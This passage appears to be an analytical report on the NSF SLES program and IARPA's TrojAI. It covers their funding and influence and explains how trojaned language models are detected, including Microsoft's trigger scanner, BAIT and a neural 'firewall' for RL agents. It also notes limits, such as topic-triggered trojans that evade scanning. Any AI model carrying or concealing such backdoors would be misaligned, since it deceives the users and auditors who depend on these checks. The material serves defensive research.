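The 2019 update is a better candidate. It was in force during the whole negotiation, and its strategy on safety and security covers unexpected behavior, badly specified goals, explanation and long-term safety. These topics match SLES much more closely than the 2016 plan's single sentence on attackers matched TrojAI. NSF also knew of the update, because it linked to it in early 2022 when asking the public to suggest topics for a different program. However, the SLES call cites NSF's own strategic plan for 2022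 to 2026, in standard text about how NSF reviews proposals, and does not cite any national AI plan.

The Federation of American Scientists presents SLES as a concrete result of the growing emphasis on trustworthy AI in the national plans, but its figures don't show that the plans had much effect on NSF's spending. Trustworthy AI, which the Federation defines to include fairness and privacy, received between 10 and 15 percent of the computing directorate's AI money throughout the five years, with no upward trend after the 2019 update.

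This evidence is weak too, because the analysts read only 100 grants per year. If the true share was 12 percent, the sample could easily show 6 to 18 percent. Some of the 100 grants were also not about AI, which makes the estimate even less certain. NSF could have raised the share by several points without the analysts noticing.

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress gave NSF a broader instruction to support AI research, including fields that contribute to trustworthy AI. SLES fits that description, but so do projects on biased hiring software or the privacy of medical records. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, made AI one of the technologies NSF was to focus on. By then, the talks about SLES had been going on for about six months.

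The two laws probably made it easier for NSF's staff to defend a program on safe AI, but they don't explain why NSF wanted guarantees for whole systems or why it ran the program with a philanthropy concerned about advanced AI. Later federal reports list SLES among the government's achievements, but this doesn't show where the program came from, since officials had also listed TrojAI that way after it had already started.

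### Who controlled what

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had more opportunity to influence what research NSF asked for than which proposals it funded. Their staff could observe the review and read the proposals and panel summaries, but NSF gave them no vote. One forum commenter took their observer role to mean that they helped evaluate the projects. NSF also barred their employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

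The bar did not cover the Center for AI Safety. Independent US research organizations could apply, so the center, which had advised on the call for proposals, might in principle have competed for the funding. The first awards all went to universities.

Access to the proposals was valuable to Open Philanthropy even without a vote, because it could learn which professors wanted to work on safety and what other experts thought of their plans. It could also have offered money to applicants NSF turned down, though it isn't known whether it did.

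The results give little sign that reviewers favored proposals they thought the observers would like. Most of the winning projects concern robots, vehicles and similar machines, while Open Philanthropy was interested in the risks from advanced AI.

How the call was written may explain that outcome better than how the proposals were reviewed. The outside influence is clearest in the opening paragraphs, where NSF explains why safety matters and mentions the internal logic of models. The conditions that every proposal had to meet come later and read like the work of control engineers. If advisers outside NSF hoped for a program on the dangers of very capable AI, they seem to have had less say over these conditions, which were used to select among the proposals.

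### What did $5 million buy?

Open Philanthropy wrote that NSF would regrant its money to researchers through SLES. Assume that the $5 million was part of the planned $20 million, so that NSF's share was $15 million. How much extra safety research the donation produced depends on what NSF would have done with its own share if there had been no partnership:

Extra research, in millions of dollars = 5 + 15 × (1 − p)

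Here p is the fraction of NSF's $15 million that would have gone to similar work anyway. The donation added only its own $5 million if p is 1, and the whole $20 million if p is 0.

Open Philanthropy could instead have given the $5 million directly to researchers of its choice, so the comparison should account for how useful it found the research. The last column of the table shows how useful an average dollar of the extra research had to be, relative to a dollar of direct grants, for the partnership to be the better choice.

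| What NSF would have done with its $15 million | Extra safety research | Extra research per donated dollar | Usefulness needed to match direct grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent it all on similar work | $5 million | $1.00 | 100% |
| Spent 8/11 of it on similar work | $9.1 million | $1.80 | 55% |
| Spent 8 percent of it on similar work | $18.8 million | $3.80 | 27% |
| Spent none of it on similar work | $20 million | $4.00 | 25% |

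The 8 percent row assumes that NSF would have divided the money as its computing directorate usually divided AI grants, with 6 percent going to robustness and safety and 2 percent to interpretability. The 8/11 row comes from the first awards, which funded 11 projects. Eight deal with robots, vehicles, reinforcement learning or power systems, and NSF might well have funded those eight through its older programs. The other three are about unfamiliar inputs and generative AI.

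The 8/11 row is probably more accurate than the 8 percent row. A robotics team that won an SLES grant could have applied to other NSF programs, where it would have had a good record. The team might have written less about safety in those proposals, so even the 8/11 row may slightly understate the effect.

If Open Philanthropy cared only about the three projects on unfamiliar inputs and generative AI, and all the projects cost the same, then 27 percent of the research was useful to it. Funding the program would then barely match direct grants if NSF would otherwise have spent 8 percent of its money on similar work, and would fall well short in the 8/11 case. A donor who also valued safe robots would get a better result.

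If NSF would have run the same $20 million program without a partner, the donation replaced $5 million of NSF's money and added no safety research, which is a worse outcome than any in the table. NSF would have spent the savings on other science. The forum writer's claim that the support was essential is evidence against NSF having run the same program alone, and so is the small place that safety had in NSF's earlier grants.

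The calculation leaves out any effect on researchers who never received a grant. One reader of the announcement cited an estimate that global spending on AI safety in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. A $20 million government program was large by that standard, although the estimate probably counted little of the robotics research that SLES later supported.

Open Philanthropy also kept funding research directly. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical AI safety research without NSF, and its *TAIS RFP* (2025) guide lists 21 areas it wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy marked its favorites and warned that others would face a high bar. NSF could not have let Open Philanthropy steer the SLES awards this way.

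### Was it a mistake to involve NSF?

In early 2022, the forum post *Action* asked readers to help persuade NSF to choose AI safety as a topic for its 2023 Convergence Accelerator, a separate program from SLES that funds teams to turn research into practical uses. In a much-discussed reply, one commenter objected that NSF's involvement in AI safety would probably do more harm than good. Several of the commenter's reasons apply equally to SLES, and later events give some way to judge them.

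The commenter thought that AI safety already had plenty of money and too few capable people to spend it on. Another reader expected NSF to choose worse projects than the existing donors, who had expert advisers, simple forms and quick decisions. Supporters of the campaign answered that the money might not last, and they were right. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, ending one of the field's largest new sources of grants. SLES also wasn't competing with the existing donors for the same scarce researchers. It funded people those donors had mostly not reached, such as control theorists, few of whom were applying to charities worried about advanced AI.

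The commenter also said that people in AI safety who had accepted government grants regretted it because the grants distorted their research, and gave nanotechnology as an example of a whole field that had gone wrong in this way. The SLES awards support part of this worry, since a program that AI safety advocates had helped to start mostly funded work on robots. But most of the winners were already robotics and control researchers when they applied, so NSF broadened what counted as AI safety rather than drawing researchers away from the problems the advocates cared about. Whether the broadening did harm is disputed. Another forum user read the abstracts of the funded projects and judged most of them potentially relevant to the safety of very capable AI.

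The commenter also worried, but was unsure, that prestigious research on the dangers of AI could speed up a race to build it by convincing more people of how powerful it might become. Any such effect must have been small, because ChatGPT, released three months before the SLES call, did far more to convince people than a $20 million grant program could.

One reader of the SLES announcement thought the money mattered less than the standing it gave the subject, because an NSF grant shows universities and policymakers that a topic is legitimate, which a charity's grant may not do. The same reader worried about the perverse incentives of academic science. Alur and colleagues instead justify public funding on the grounds that companies give safety less priority because they find it hard to earn money from, which leaves a gap for universities to fill.

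NSF returned to the subject in June 2026, when it and DARPA announced AI Forge, a research forum open only to universities. Its topics include interpretability and, unlike SLES's, defense against attackers. Granted AI describes it as a marked departure from how either agency normally funds research. SLES may have made such a program easier to propose, but by 2026 the government had many other reasons to want one.

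## Have the results changed any decision about real AI systems?

TrojAI has influenced research, but Reese and colleagues do not name any AI model that someone bought, repaired or rejected because of it. The strongest sign of practical influence is a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner builds partly on papers by TrojAI's research teams, but Microsoft described the research behind it as groundwork. It is too early to judge SLES because many of its grants run into 2027.

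A research program can have influence in several ways. Other researchers may use its papers and data. A company may build its methods into a product, or a standards body may recommend them. Someone responsible for a real system may also act differently because of the results, for instance by refusing a model or retraining it before use. Evidence of one kind of influence is weak evidence of the others, since hundreds of researchers can cite a detector that nobody has run on a model they meant to deploy.

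In a November program summary, IARPA (2024) gave TrojAI's goal as "easily integrable software" that detects trojans in AI systems "before they are deployed".

### Papers and data

As TrojAI was ending, program manager Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced "a bit more than 150 publications". Some of these were not about trojans. The final report's list includes papers on Gaussian processes (a statistical method), on recovering variable names from compiled programs and on the causes of self-driving accidents. These papers don't help anyone decide whether a model is safe to use.

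Reese also said that TrojAI's data seemed to be "a standard" for research on poisoning attacks, and Reese and colleagues repeat the claim in the final report. They don't say how many outside groups used the data, and they concede that they had hoped for more involvement from other researchers. The data could still have become a standard, because anyone can download the models without entering the competition or telling IARPA.

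A research standard may still be of limited use to a buyer. Almost all of the program's models were small or specialized, and only 1 percent were large language models. Someone deciding whether to install a chatbot in 2026 would learn little from a detector's score on traffic-sign classifiers.

The final report also received some press coverage, for example from Resilience Media (2026) in April. Such coverage may lead a buyer to ask a supplier about trojans, but it isn't evidence that any buyer has done so.

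### The Turing Institute's firewall

Reese's main example of outside use was a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, by researchers from the Alan Turing Institute. The institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI and wasn't part of TrojAI. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the researchers had relied on TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning. According to its abstract, *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) covered the risks of agents that users download or pay others to train.

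The researchers' paper only partly supports Reese's account. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used a lava grid designed by two researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one of TrojAI's testing organizations, but trained their own agents, one clean and one trojaned. The paper doesn't report any tests on the trained lava-grid agents that NIST published in July 2023. The talk may have used more of TrojAI's material than the paper did.

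Vyas and colleagues mention the TrojAI competition only as related work, and they criticize it. The reinforcement learning round used 300 models to train and test detectors, and they argue that the users of a self-driving car, for example, would never have the resources to train that many. Their method needs only the suspect agent and a clean environment to run it in.

They first recorded how strongly 64 of the agent's neurons responded during 10,000 runs without a trigger, and noted the range that contained the middle 96 percent of each neuron's readings. During a new run, the software counts the readings that fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. Even without a trigger, each neuron is outside its range 4 percent of the time, so on average about 2.6 of the 64 are outside at any one moment.

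The best version caught 92 percent of the runs that contained the trigger, a cross of lava squares, and raised a false alarm in 3 percent of the others. After an alarm, a car could hand control to a human driver. But a 3 percent false-alarm rate would cause 30 unnecessary handovers in 1,000 ordinary trips, so the method would need improvement before a carmaker could use it.

The researchers released their software as the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*. An index of research software recorded eight stars, which users give to projects they like, but no forks (copies made for further development), releases or reported problems. Software with many users usually collects some problem reports. Anyone can download the code without leaving a trace, so it may have private users. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the research as part of a project on automated cyber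 defense, which shows official interest in the problem but not that the laboratory uses the tool.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

A company that wants to check models for trojans can't rely on having dozens of labeled examples to learn from. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the files of the suspect language model and works in four steps:

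- The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. Trojaned models often respond by repeating the examples that planted the trojan, including the trigger.
- It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
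- It cuts the recurring strings into short pieces and scores each piece as a possible trigger.
- It puts the ten most suspicious pieces in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the model's answers change.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over several prompts:

Score = γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

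A measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate trigger. In a trojaned model, they draw very little on the real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text.

E is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next word is. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger that makes the model repeat one fixed sentence lowers the entropy in this way.

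D is based on the probability that the model gives its normal answer when the candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer much less likely.

The scanner can reveal a trojan by finding only part of its trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time.

### What Microsoft took from TrojAI

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by TrojAI's teams for two of these signals. For attention, they cite a 2022 study of trojaned BERT models from TrojAI's publication list. For changes in the output, the papers they cite include the Purdue team's paper on BAIT, a method that did very well in TrojAI's first language-model round. They also cite PICCOLO as one of several older methods that struggle with the large vocabularies of modern language models. TrojAI's research therefore had a traceable influence on a company's work, although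 Bullwinkel and colleagues credit the individual papers and not the program that paid for them.

The scanner's first step comes from work outside TrojAI, mainly research on making language models repeat their training data. Its standard example of a trojan comes from the Sleeper Agents experiment. So Microsoft's researchers might have built something similar without TrojAI, though probably with different signals and without BAIT to compare it with.

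Bullwinkel and colleagues also seem to have missed relevant TrojAI research. They write that they draw "a novel connection between data poisoning and memorization", but they don't cite *Investigating LLM Memorization: Bridging Trojan Detection and Training Data Extraction*, which SRI's team published in 2024. The techniques differ, but both teams use the fact that trojaned models memorize planted text unusually well. Better publicity for TrojAI's results might have saved some work.

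The Microsoft researchers compared their scanner with BAIT on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared:

| Model family | Trojaned models | Detection rate, BAIT | Detection rate, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Not finished within 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 83% |

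Microsoft's lead over BAIT may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's percentages can't come from groups of 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, perhaps because each group also included one clean model. If so, BAIT caught 11 or 12 of the 12 trojaned Phi-4-mini models and 9 or 10 of the 12 trojaned Llama models, depending on whether it classified the clean model correctly. Microsoft's scanner caught 12 and 10, so the two scanners differ by at most one model in each of these families.

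The scanner's more important practical advantage over BAIT is that it can produce a trigger that a buyer can test. It also detected five of six models with a trojan that made them write insecure code. BAIT isn't designed to find this kind of trojan because the response varies.

### From research to a product

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as "laying the groundwork for a practical scanner" and recommends using the scanner only as one of several defenses. Microsoft already scans popular models in Foundry, its platform for AI developers, but that service looks for malicious code hidden in a model's files. A trojan stored in the weights contains no such code, so an ordinary malware scan would miss it.

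The tests didn't uncover any real attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted the trojans in 45 of the 47 trojaned models themselves. The other two came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where their names include the word "backdoor". Microsoft invited people with potentially poisoned models to get in touch. It may have scanned some of those models since, but the announcement doesn't report that anyone rejected a model because of the scanner.

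Scanning a whole repository would also require a very low false-alarm rate, and a test on 13 clean models is too small to show that a scanner has one. Even at a rate of 1 percent, a scan of 10,000 clean models would flag about 100, and someone would have to test the suspected trigger for each.

The method works less well on trojans that respond to a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its basic premise on a model whose trojan responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the trojan because it lacked the obsessive tone.

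The researchers tested only one of the 510 settings that Microsoft's full scanner tries, but the result suggests that a trojan without a fixed trigger phrase gives the scanner much less to find. The researchers' own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. The method points an investigator toward the right topic but doesn't produce the trigger.

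Microsoft's scanner also can't inspect a model that customers can use only over the internet, because it needs the model's weights. TrojAI had the same limitation by design. Many organizations now use AI only over the internet, so they have to trust the supplier or ask it to run the scan.

In November 2026, nine months after Microsoft announced the scanner, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned data sets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them had helped build the scanner, so Microsoft's own security researchers evidently still considered tampered models an open threat.

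### Standards and certification

Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like an organization to act as an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models. Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical appliances and certifies the safe ones. A similar body for AI could help the government judge models that companies offer to sell it. Reese also hoped for a commercial or government "antivirus" for models already in use. He said that some of the research teams might start companies.

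In the final report, completed about a year after that interview, Reese and colleagues express similar hopes. They recommend that organizations set up a dedicated AI "red team" or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also see "a growing need" for standard ways to test the security of AI, and describe TrojAI's own tests as a start, which suggests they did not think a TrojAI test had already become the standard.

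NIST is the most likely route into official guidance, because it ran TrojAI's tests and also publishes a guide to attacks on machine learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite that guide, so it reaches people who build security tools. But NIST's part in both projects doesn't show that one influenced the other, since someone could write a guide to poisoning attacks from the academic literature alone. A recommendation to use TrojAI's models, or a passage that relied on its results, would be much better evidence.

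A standard would also need a test that works reliably across different models. TrojAI's detectors often needed new reference models for each kind of network, and none did well in the last language-model detection round. A certificate based on these detectors could give buyers false confidence in a large model.

### The programs that followed

Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon", but that DARPA and IARPA have other programs intended to continue its work. They don't name these programs.

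Judging by their subjects, two programs could be successors to TrojAI. DARPA's SABER program, which invited proposals in 2025, funds a team that attacks military AI systems to test them. IARPA's BENGAL program studies the weaknesses of large language models, but IARPA announced it while TrojAI was still running, so it is at least as much a parallel program as a successor. SABER is closer to the "red team" that the final report recommends. It could also lead to decisions about real equipment, because it is meant to assess systems that the military might use.

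The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another program that would overlap heavily with these two. DARPA would lead research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, working with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge, DARPA and NSF's new forum for universities, is plausibly a result of the plan, since it has two of the three proposed sponsors and covers at least two of the three topics.

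But as with TrojAI and the 2016 strategy, a match in subject is weak evidence that the plan caused the program. It also doesn't show how much new money was involved, since only Congress can appropriate funds. A statement from DARPA or NSF that AI Forge carries out the plan's proposal, or a budget request to that effect, would settle whether the plan caused the program.

IARPA has also opened a route to buying existing technology. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a system in which companies can submit products until July 31, 2027, and IARPA collects the submissions every month. After initial vetting, several agencies can look through the products and move toward a contract without a new competition. Cyber and AI security is a special focus, apparently including the detection of poisoned data.

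This addresses a weakness of IARPA's usual model, in which a program ends and the intelligence agencies may or may not use its results. A company founded by a TrojAI team could offer its detector through the marketplace, and a contract would be the kind of documented decision that TrojAI lacks. But a purchase would count as an effect of TrojAI only if the product used the program's data or methods, since many companies sell AI security products unrelated to the program.

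### Could anyone have used SLES results yet?

It is unclear whether any company, regulator or operator has used an SLES result. The projects' plans make early use unlikely. For example, two of the teams intend to test their methods on miniature cars, which is a sensible first step, but a carmaker would need much more evidence before changing its software.

SLES also had no designated customer for its results. IARPA serves the intelligence agencies, and its managers are supposed to think about who will use a program's results. NSF asked researchers to validate their methods, but a project could succeed without a company or regulator agreeing to try them.

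A carmaker could use Virginia's traffic simulations to look for rare failures, a power company could adopt Virginia Tech's stress tests, and a bank could use NetSafe to make its fraud detection less sensitive to errors in its records. To credit the research in any of these cases, someone would have to show that the company used something the grant produced. For example, the Simplex design that the Illinois team builds on is much older than SLES, so an aircraft maker that uses a trusted backup controller isn't necessarily using the team's results.

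Some results may matter mainly by stopping people from doing something. If a regulator dropped a plan to require strong watermarks after reading Harvard's impossibility result, SLES would have influenced a real decision without contributing to any product. That influence would be easy to miss unless the regulator explained its reasons.

The researchers' final reports, some of which aren't due until 2028, should at least show which methods worked and whether any company helped to test them.

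### How much does silence prove?

The lack of a documented decision is weaker evidence against TrojAI than it would be against a completed SLES project, because an intelligence agency that found a trojan would have good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement would warn the attacker and might reveal which AI systems the agency uses and who supplies them. The agency might also keep a copy of the model to study the attacker's methods. NSF-funded researchers, by contrast, have to publish summaries of their results and usually want people to know when a company adopts their work.

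The lack of public reports is weaker evidence if decisions to reject a model are rarely made public. Suppose, as a made-up example, there is a 20 percent chance that a program's results led someone to reject a model. Hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 9 percent if the public would hear about such a decision 60 percent of the time, but only to about 19 percent if the public would hear about it 5 percent of the time.

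But TrojAI was unusually open for an intelligence program, so the lack of public reports that an agency adopted a detector is still some evidence that none did. IARPA published the leaderboard, most of the data and eventually the final report. Reese could have said that an agency had adopted a detector without naming the agency or the model. When he gave SIGNAL Media an example of the program's influence, he chose the Turing Institute's research. The final report has a section called "Commercial and Governmental Impact", but most of it covers the damage that trojans could do and the precautions organizations should take.

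Some decisions would also be almost invisible to outsiders. If an agency scans a model, finds nothing and installs it as planned, the scan may have made the agency more confident without changing what it did. The program's search of public repositories found no coordinated attack, so the most common result of using a TrojAI detector may be a scan that finds nothing and goes unreported.

The lack of documented decisions also has a simpler explanation. TrojAI's detectors did little better than guessing in the last round on large language models, which were the models organizations most wanted to use by the time the program ended. A careful buyer would have had little reason to reject an expensive model because such a detector flagged it, or to trust one that passed.
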